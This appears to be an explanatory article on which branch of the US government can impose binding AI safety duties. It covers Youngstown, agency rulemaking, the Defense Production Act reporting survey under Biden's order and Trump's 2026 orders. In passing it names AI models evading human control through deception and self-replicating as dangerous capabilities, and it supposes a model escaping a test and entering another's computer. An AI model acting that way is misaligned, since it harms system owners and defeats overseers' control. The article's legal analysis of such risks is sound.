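# Presidential and Congressional Authority over AI Safety Rules in the United States

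## What makes a federal rule binding, and where do executive orders fit?

Presidential and congressional authority over AI safety concerns who in the US federal government can impose binding duties on the companies that build advanced AI. Such duties might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report the results, guard the model against theft, or keep it off the market. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute that imposes any of these duties. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both signed executive orders on AI, and officials have also used older laws on exports and defence supply to deal with particular companies. How much of this activity is legally binding depends on general American public law, most of which Congress and the courts made without AI in mind.

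The Constitution places all federal legislative power in Congress. It gives the president the "executive Power", the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, command of the armed forces, and the leading role in foreign affairs. A president may recommend or veto bills but may not enact them. To bind private companies, a president must therefore rely on either the Constitution itself or delegated authority, which is power that Congress has given the president or an agency by statute. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone, according to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*, a guide from Congress's research service.

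Congress can delegate broad powers to the president. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that presidents still use, authorises the president to make companies put national defence contracts ahead of other work and to allocate materials. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress can also authorise a president's action after the fact. In 1923 President Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska that included submerged land, though it was doubtful that any statute let him do so. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had supplied any missing authority decades after Harding acted, when it acknowledged the reserve in the Alaska Statehood Act.

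### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

An executive order is a signed, published presidential directive, addressed mainly to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or sets a procedure for issuing one. A 1962 order by President John F. Kennedy routes drafts through the White House budget office (the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB) and the attorney general, but, as Richards notes, the White House faces no penalty for skipping these steps and has sometimes done so. Presidents can therefore issue orders quickly. Executive orders are one of several instruments that news reports tend to lump together as "AI rules".

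| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, including the president | Agencies, prosecutors and courts; private plaintiffs where Congress lets them sue | A later statute, or a court ruling that it breaches the Constitution |
| Agency regulation | Companies and people within reach of the underlying statute, and the agency itself | The agency, with whatever penalties Congress provided; courts | A new rulemaking, a statute or a court ruling |
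| Executive order | Federal agencies; private parties only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power | The president, who can direct and usually dismiss officials; agencies and courts where a statute attaches penalties | A new order from any president, a court ruling, or a statute unless the power is the president's alone |
| Presidential memorandum | As for an executive order | As for an executive order | As for an executive order |
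| OMB memorandum | Executive agencies | OMB, through its hold on budgets and management | A new OMB memorandum or a presidential directive |
| Guidance | No outside party, by its own force | No one directly; the agency must enforce the statute or regulation behind it | The agency withdraws it |
| Voluntary commitment | No one, unless the parties turn it into a contract | Courts, if there is a contract; otherwise only public and political pressure | Either side walks away |

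The middle of this ranking is approximate. An executive order that rests on a strong statute can bind a company as tightly as a regulation, but an order without statutory or constitutional authority only states the president's preferences. Regulations still rank above orders because a president ordinarily cannot repeal a regulation with a signature alone, and the agency must go back through the procedure it used to issue the rule.

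Executive orders and presidential memoranda differ little in law. The Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, an opinion from January 2000, concluded that a presidential action's legal effect depends on its substance, not the document's title, and that both kinds stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts again. However, executive orders with general legal effect must be published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, while a memorandum is published there only if the president determines that it has such effect. National security memoranda may be partly classified.

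An executive order that applies to "federal agencies" may not cover the whole government, depending on how it defines "agency". Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), excluded independent regulatory agencies from its definition. These include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

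The last column of the table matters to AI companies because they plan years ahead. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the policy in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. Congress could prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with several sets of sanctions on Russia. Congress can also revoke an order, but a president who likes the order will veto the bill, and one study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. It is often easier for Congress to deny funding, as it did in 2009 when it barred the use of funds to carry out one section of an order on how agencies make rules.

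The law can sometimes indirectly enforce the promises at the bottom of the table. A developer that advertises a safety commitment to customers and ignores it might face a deception claim under consumer-protection law. The duty comes from the statute against deception, and the developer could escape it in future by openly withdrawing the promise.

### The steel seizure and Justice Jackson's three categories

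The leading case on presidential power began with a labour dispute. In 1952, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for April 9. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would endanger American troops fighting in Korea. Hours before the strike, he signed Executive Order 10340, which directed the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

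In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found no statute that authorised the seizure. The government did not rely on one, and it had decided against using a seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act because it considered the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Black also rejected the government's constitutional arguments. He held that the president's command of the armed forces did not let him take private property at home to settle a labour dispute, and that his duty to execute laws did not let him make them. Black observed that Truman's order had the form of a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy, and authorised an official to issue further regulations, but Congress, which could have passed such a statute, had not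 done so.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson thought that a president's power varies with what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three groups.

**When Congress has authorised the action**, the president's authority is at its maximum, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate. This would apply to a president who used the Defense Production Act to make a chip manufacturer fill a military order for AI processors ahead of its commercial orders.

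**Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the two branches may share authority or it may be unclear which one holds it. Suppose a president tells agencies to invite developers to lend unreleased models to government testers, and no statute provides for or forbids this. The president can direct the agencies and no company has to take part, so a challenger would have few grounds to object. A compulsory scheme would be much harder to defend, because Congress holds the power to regulate private commerce and does not transfer it to the president by staying silent.

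**Congress has expressed a contrary will.** The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress had no power to legislate on the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this group because Congress had already provided for the seizure or condemnation of property in three statutory schemes, and Truman had used none of them. If a statute allowed a judge to halt a dangerous AI model after a hearing, a president who skipped the judge and halted the model by order would be repeating Truman's mistake.

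Jackson described his grouping as somewhat over-simplified, and the Supreme Court has since said that real cases fall along a spectrum. Two factors from the 1952 case help place AI cases on it: whether Congress has rejected a similar proposal and whether there is a long practice of similar presidential actions. In 1947 Congress rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures, and Black and Justice Felix Frankfurter both treated the rejection as evidence against Truman. A defeated AI bill could hurt a later president in the same way, though probably less, because in 1947 Congress had also enacted a different procedure for dealing with strikes. As for long practice, in 1915 the Court upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from private claims after Congress had tolerated at least 252 similar orders. Presidents have been issuing directives on AI for less than a decade,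 so they have little past practice to cite.

The 1952 opinions differ on whether an emergency would give the president more power. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed procedures for such a crisis. Where it had prescribed none, he wrote, the president's power to act would depend on the gravity of the situation. A president could cite that passage if an AI system posed a sudden danger for which Congress had made no provision. Jackson distrusted this argument, and suspected that the framers had too, because emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But he did not think that judges alone could keep power in legislators' hands, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

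### How an agency makes a regulation

Most binding federal rules for companies come from agencies using authority delegated by Congress. Agencies usually make these rules through notice and comment, a process set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register and identifies the statute that authorises it. Anyone, including affected companies, may then send written comments. The agency must consider them and publish a final rule with an explanation, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. A company that objects can sue, and a court will strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its statute, skipped a required step or failed to give a reasoned explanation for its choice.

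This process often takes more than a year, while AI developers release new models every few months. The act lets an agency skip notice and comment for good cause, such as an emergency, and for military and foreign affairs functions. An agency may also issue guidance without notice and comment, but guidance does not bind the public. An agency in a hurry therefore has an incentive to label a rule as guidance, or a domestic problem as foreign affairs, and companies have a reason to challenge the label in court.

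The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so no one can challenge an executive order for skipping notice and comment. This protection is limited because a president seldom carries out an order in person. Opponents sue the officials who do, and a court can set aside those officials' actions if they conflict with a statute. When an order only tells an agency to write a regulation, companies generally have no new obligations until the agency finishes it.

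### How far an old statute will stretch

Congress has passed no general AI safety statute, so the executive branch must rely on laws written for other purposes to bind developers. Two lines of Supreme Court decisions have made that harder.

Under the major questions doctrine, the Court requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political significance. Judges are most skeptical when an agency claims a sweeping new power under a long-standing statute. For example, the Court used the doctrine to reject the cancellation of student debt under a statute that let the education secretary "waive or modify" loan requirements. A licensing system for all frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable level at a given time, would be an obvious candidate for rejection on the same grounds if an agency based it on a few general words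 in a statute from the 1950s or 1970s.

Courts have not settled whether the doctrine restrains the president as well as agencies. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Among other powers, the act allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" imports. Six justices agreed that this word does not cover tariffs, but for different reasons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) describes. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown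 Jackson thought that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, believed that Congress had authorised the tariffs and that the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs statutes.

So no majority supported using the doctrine against a president. A government lawyer defending an AI measure would point this out, and would add that tariffs are a tax, and that taxing belongs to Congress in a way that blocking a foreign transaction does not. The majority said the other verbs in IEEPA, such as "block" and "prohibit", describe actions a president might take to sanction foreigners or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. An AI measure aimed at foreign access to a model would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the tariffs did. A purely domestic safety rule would not, because the statute deals with foreign threats and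 with property in which foreigners have an interest.

Gorsuch warned that unless courts demand clear authority, Congress may find it almost impossible to retrieve powers that drift to the executive. The president can veto a bill that would take a power back, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Courts are also limited in what they can do. After the ruling, Trump proclaimed new tariffs under a different statute that no president had used for that purpose before, though Congress had capped tariffs under it at 15% and 150 days.

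The other line of cases concerns ordinary ambiguity in statutes. From 1984, under a precedent called *Chevron*, a court that found a statute unclear had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), where six justices held that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still consider an agency's view, especially where it draws on technical expertise, but they may not defer to it simply because the text is ambiguous.

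Roll Call reported that when the justices heard the case, Kagan objected that Congress knows it will leave gaps because it "can hardly see a week in the future" on some subjects, such as artificial intelligence. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024), written before the decision, predicted a dramatic effect on agencies' ability to regulate in several important areas. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, expected less immediate damage. It considered most major parts of Biden's order unlikely to be affected, but noted that companies had gained another way to challenge AI regulation.

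Suppose a safety agency has power over "devices" and decides that an AI model is one. Before 2024, the agency needed only a permissible reading of an unclear word. Now a judge decides the best reading, and the agency's must match it. Congress can still pass a statute that expressly tells an agency to define "frontier model" and set testing standards, and under *Loper Bright* a court must respect that choice while enforcing its limits. The wording of those limits therefore matters more, and legislators will want them tighter if they mistrust the executive and looser if they fear that the technology will change faster than the statute.

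### The small print at the end of an executive order

Nearly every executive order closes with the same few sentences, which determine much of what the order can do. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes them.

Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". If a statute forbids what the order requires, the official must follow the statute. If a statute leaves the official some discretion, the order directs how to use it. A companion clause preserves the powers Congress has given agency heads, so the order does not transfer those powers to anyone else. Government lawyers often cite such language in court as proof that an order cannot be unlawful. Judges have accepted this argument when an agency had a lawful way to comply, but rejected it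 when the order's plain instruction was itself illegal. In 2018, the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected it for an order that withheld grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The president had no power to add that condition to money that Congress controlled.

The order is also "subject to the availability of appropriations". Only Congress can provide money, and an agency may not spend what it does not have. An agency told to test AI models can do little testing if it cannot pay for the engineers and computers. Congress can thus undermine an order without voting to repeal it, either by cutting its funding or by never providing any.

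The last of the standard clauses states that the order creates no "right or benefit" that anyone can enforce against the United States. For example, Executive Order 14409 gave several officials 60 days to design a way of assessing the cyber abilities of AI models. If they had missed the deadline, no developer or citizen could have used the order to sue them into meeting it. Enforcing the deadline was up to the president. The clause does not prevent lawsuits that challenge an order as unlawful. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order by President Clinton that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. The challengers won by arguing that the order conflicted with labour law, not by claiming a right under it.

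## Can an executive order impose duties on AI developers?

The clearest test is section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It directed the secretary of commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful models, citing the Defense Production Act as the legal basis. Much of the rest of the order placed lighter demands on developers. For example, it directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write voluntary guidelines for testing models.

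### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the secretary 90 days to start collecting information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that it intended to. The order's text in the Federal Register defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests.

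These companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held each model's weights (its parameters), and how the company guarded them
- how each model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make it safer.

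Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Until NIST issued its testing guidance, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication. But section 4.2 did not require anyone to run a test, fix a fault or delay a release. If a developer found that its model could help someone make a weapon, it had to report the finding but could then release the model without breaching the order.

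### Which models and clusters crossed the line

No one can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order judged a model's likely abilities by the amount of computation used to train it. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications).

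A common estimate of a model's training compute is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

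6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer would have to report this model, which is 20% over the threshold. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 0.96 × 10²⁶ and the developer would not have to report it, though the model would probably be only slightly less capable. The total also depends on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and the estimate counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the original total would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

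For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens would exceed it. The order does not explain the difference, but specialised biological models tend to be much smaller than general ones, and a small one might still help someone design a pathogen.

The cluster test covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The government could use the test to learn who could train a reportable model, whether or not they had started.

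### The survey power in the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) for the statutory authority that *Youngstown* requires. The section lets the president obtain information and require reports from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of how well American industry can support national defence.

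An earlier executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey manufacturers, typically about their staff, suppliers, finances and research. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau and the Pentagon would survey about 500 organisations on what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry.

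Anyone who wilfully fails to provide information required by a mandatory survey faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. A large AI developer would not worry about the fine but might worry about prison or a court order. The government must generally keep information confidential if the company asks. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry in advance and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

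The bureau sent AI developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. The order bound the secretary of commerce, and companies then had a duty to answer the survey because section 705 made it legally binding.

Another part of section 4.2 relied on IEEPA, the statute at issue in the tariff case. It directed the secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Biden based this on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015. Because IEEPA deals with foreign threats, it could not support the main reporting duty.

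### The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey covered only the companies that the bureau had identified. On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a standing rule that would have required developers to identify themselves (Federal Register, 2024). It would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone else in the United States.

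Each quarter, a developer would have had to notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the subjects listed in Biden's order and any other safety or national security concerns. The developer would have had 30 days to answer. A developer with no further qualifying activity would still have had to confirm this for the next seven quarters.

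The proposal also raised the network speed in the cluster test to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. It left biological models to a separate survey. In a note, the bureau said it would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, although chips often perform them as a single step. If it had counted them as one, the trillion-parameter model above would have come to 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and would not have had to be reported.

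The rule would have affected few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. Some critics thought the rule measured the wrong thing. Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. One difficulty, shown in the worked example, is that two models with nearly the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The order addressed this by having the secretary update the thresholds regularly.

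### Does the statute cover safety reports?

The proposal also contained the government's fullest legal argument for the reporting duty. The military's suppliers already use AI in aircraft, missile launchers, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The department reasoned that if these suppliers are going to build dual-use models into their products, the government needs to know which companies can make such models, whether the models behave reliably and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government could also use test results to judge whether it needed to invest in defences against adversaries who used the models to develop weapons. The Act's definition of "national defense" supports this argument because it includes homeland security and "any directly related activity" as well as military production.

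The opposing argument is that a study of industrial capacity covers what companies can make for the country's defence, whereas the reports required by section 4.2 covered how dangerous a commercial product might be to the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like the work of a safety regulator than a survey office. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like supervision than study. And if the military's use of a product is enough to justify such reports, the government could demand them from most of the economy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He is mainly criticising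 subsidies for favoured industries, but the complaint applies here too.

The text of section 705 of the Defense Production Act mostly supports the government. It applies to "any person", so a company does not need to be a defence contractor, and it allows the president to require reports and record-keeping on an ongoing basis. Training plans, computing clusters and the security of model weights all bear on whether American industry could supply the military with AI in a crisis. Reports on whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon are harder to justify as a study of industrial capacity. The government would have to argue that they are "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, for instance because they would guide spending on countermeasures. That reading is plausible but not obvious, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to defer to the Commerce Department's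 view. The major questions doctrine would probably matter less, because the reporting duty affected few companies and involved little work.

No court ruled on any of this. The reporting duty was probably lawful, with the biological weapons results its most vulnerable part.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct. On January 23, Trump signed another order, directing officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

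The revocation ended the secretary's obligation to collect reports, and no regulation separately required companies to submit them. Comments on the proposed rule had closed on October 11, 2024, which left the Biden administration just over three months to finish it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy of the proposal from that November, lists it as not finalised, and the department never issued a final version. A final rule would ordinarily have stayed in force until the department completed a new rulemaking to repeal it.

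Trump's revocation did not affect section 705 or the earlier order that delegates its authority to the Commerce Department. The secretary could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new executive order. The revocation also left in place the 2015 cyber emergency and an order on foreign users of American cloud services that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term.

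### An Act that keeps expiring

The Defense Production Act has always had a sunset clause, so most of its powers end unless Congress renews them. These powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a debate over how broad the Act should be, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes. Congress later revived them until January 30, 2026. In December 2025 it extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

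The latest extension is even shorter. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

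It is unclear whether the survey power would survive another lapse. Section 705 gives the president the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but it is not among the four provisions that the sunset clause exempts. A developer that received a survey during a lapse could argue that the power had expired, and the government could cite the two-year extension.

The House is considering a longer renewal that would narrow some of the president's powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would let the president put government contracts first only in national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit is weaker than it seems, because the president declares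 national emergencies. As of mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

### The threat against Anthropic

The government could also use the same Act to weaken a developer's own restrictions. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an ultimatum over its limits on military use of its technology. Officials raised the possibility of using the Act to force the company to comply, but the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of invoking it. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the law for Associated Press readers, and Gellis and Masnick have followed the designation on Techdirt.

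The threat concerned Title I of the Act, which lets the president put defence contracts first and make companies accept them when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

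Title I would have fitted well if the Pentagon had only wanted Anthropic to serve it before other customers. It is less clear that the government can use Title I to rewrite a supplier's terms, and no court has settled the question. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that it had never sold a version of Claude without them. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, and that a power to make companies accept contracts would be of little use if they could dictate the conditions.

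### What an order could require now

As long as the Defense Production Act remains in force, a president could restore Biden's reporting duty by executive order. A new order could go somewhat further, because section 705 also allows officials to inspect a person's "premises or property". Government lawyers might argue that this lets officials examine a model directly, though that would be a novel use of a clause that mostly concerns books and records.

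The Act would be a much weaker basis for a duty to test models or to withhold dangerous ones. Section 705 lets the government collect information, but it does not let officials order a developer to run a new test, retrain a model or delay a release. Title I exists to direct supplies towards national defence. A president who used it to keep a dangerous model off the market would be using it for nearly the opposite purpose, and would have trouble showing that software anyone can copy is scarce. The computing power that runs the software might qualify as scarce more easily.

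Where no statute gives the president power over developers, an order can still direct the agencies that regulate their customers. Executive Order 14110 did this for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It directed White House officials to coordinate steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators, through agencies that already had authority over them. It could only encourage independent regulators to consider doing the same.

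Within the limits of procurement law, a president could tell agencies to buy AI only from developers that pass a safety test. Companies that wanted federal contracts would then have a strong reason to take the test, but other companies could still release their models without taking it.

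## What do the 2026 orders and the industry commitment require?

In 2026 Trump asked AI developers for less than Biden had demanded of them. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, lets developers show the government their most capable models early but doesn't require them to. On September 29 he signed an order about terminology and, with six technology executives, a short safety pledge called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. None of these documents creates a new legal duty for a private company, but the two orders bind officials, and a company that breaks a public promise can sometimes face consequences.

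### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order concerns cyber defence. An AI model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so section 2 sets short deadlines to give defenders a head start. Within 30 days, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can join the clearinghouse voluntarily.

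Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified benchmarking process for frontier models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process is meant to measure models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, though it is slightly unclear whether this means setting the threshold, judging each model or both. NIST has only a consulting role. The order does not mention the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose independence and funding are uncertain.

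Biden's reporting duty depended on the amount of computation in a training run, which a developer could calculate. The new test is secret, so the framework is supposed to let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. Otherwise, as the German technology outlet Heise pointed out in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a company might underestimate its model and release it. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as covered.

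Once a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access for "up to 30 days before" its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these organisations to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. News reports often shortened this to 30 days before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described a month of "pre-publication access", and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) called it "pre-release model access".

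The order counts the 30 days of government access back from a model's release to early partners. A common misreading counts them back from the public release, which can shift the start date by weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1 and to the public on November 1. Under the order's wording, the government could have the model from September 1. Under the misreading, it would get the model on October 2, a day after the banks and utilities. The order does not specify when the 30 days would start if a developer released a model to the public without early partners. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for a single afternoon would meet the order's terms.

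Trump had postponed the signing in May, and earlier drafts had set the window at 90 days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. The administration therefore either conceded the shorter window before the leak or made it one of a few late changes. The number matters less in a voluntary scheme than in a regulation, because a developer can offer fewer days or none. Still, a company that releases a new model every few months would find 90 days much harder to accept than 30.

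Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Section 3 cites no statute that could support such a requirement, but the clause would help a developer in court if an official treated the framework as compulsory. The clause limits what officials can claim under section 3 but does not stop them from restricting a model under another law. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter.

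The order's only threat of punishment is in section 4, which directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The penalties come from existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Prosecutors would struggle to use these statutes against a developer whose model escaped from a test and entered someone else's system, because the main computer-crime statute generally requires that the defendant intended to gain access.

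In a statement quoted by Eastern Mirror, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He is partly right, since both presidents wanted early information about dangerous cyber abilities. But Biden's order led to a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, and Trump's has nothing comparable. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful".

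### The unpublished framework

The August 1 deadline passed without a public framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reported that the administration had still not released one by October 13. As a result, Conner wrote, outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a developer that takes part may still share models with foreign governments. When a company says it has joined, the public also has no official text to check that statement against.

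The article's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Under a true licensing system, a company applies, an official decides, and the company may not go ahead without approval. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary versions of the application and the decision, but section 3(c) disclaims any requirement for approval. The label fits only if developers believe that releasing a powerful model outside the framework would get them into trouble with the government. Heise similarly described the developers as "voluntold".

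The public record does not show that any company needed permission to release a model under the framework. But the administration cannot easily rebut the charge while the framework is secret. A published framework would show whether there is an approval step, how long officials may take, and what happens to a company that declines. Federal law generally prevents an agency from holding people to a rule that it should have published but did not, unless they actually knew about the rule. Developers that helped design the framework would fall within that exception.

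### The order on "super intelligence"

The first document of September 29 has nothing to do with safety testing. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order, number 14434 according to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*. Its main clause tells the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the older terms. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks whether the government carries out the order, sets out the rest:

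- The new terms apply to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents.
- Agencies have no date by which they must switch, and need not alter documents they have already issued.
- "Super Intelligence" takes the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, until Congress provides another.
- The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to send Trump proposed legislation defining the term.

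The order uses "superintelligence" to mean whatever the law already called AI, including quite simple software, whereas most writing about AI uses the word for something far more capable than people at nearly everything. A statute or contract that refers to "artificial intelligence" therefore keeps its meaning. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a professional association of privacy specialists, also concluded that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The president can tell officials what to call a technology, but only Congress can rewrite the statutes that regulate it. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump asked Congress to do so.

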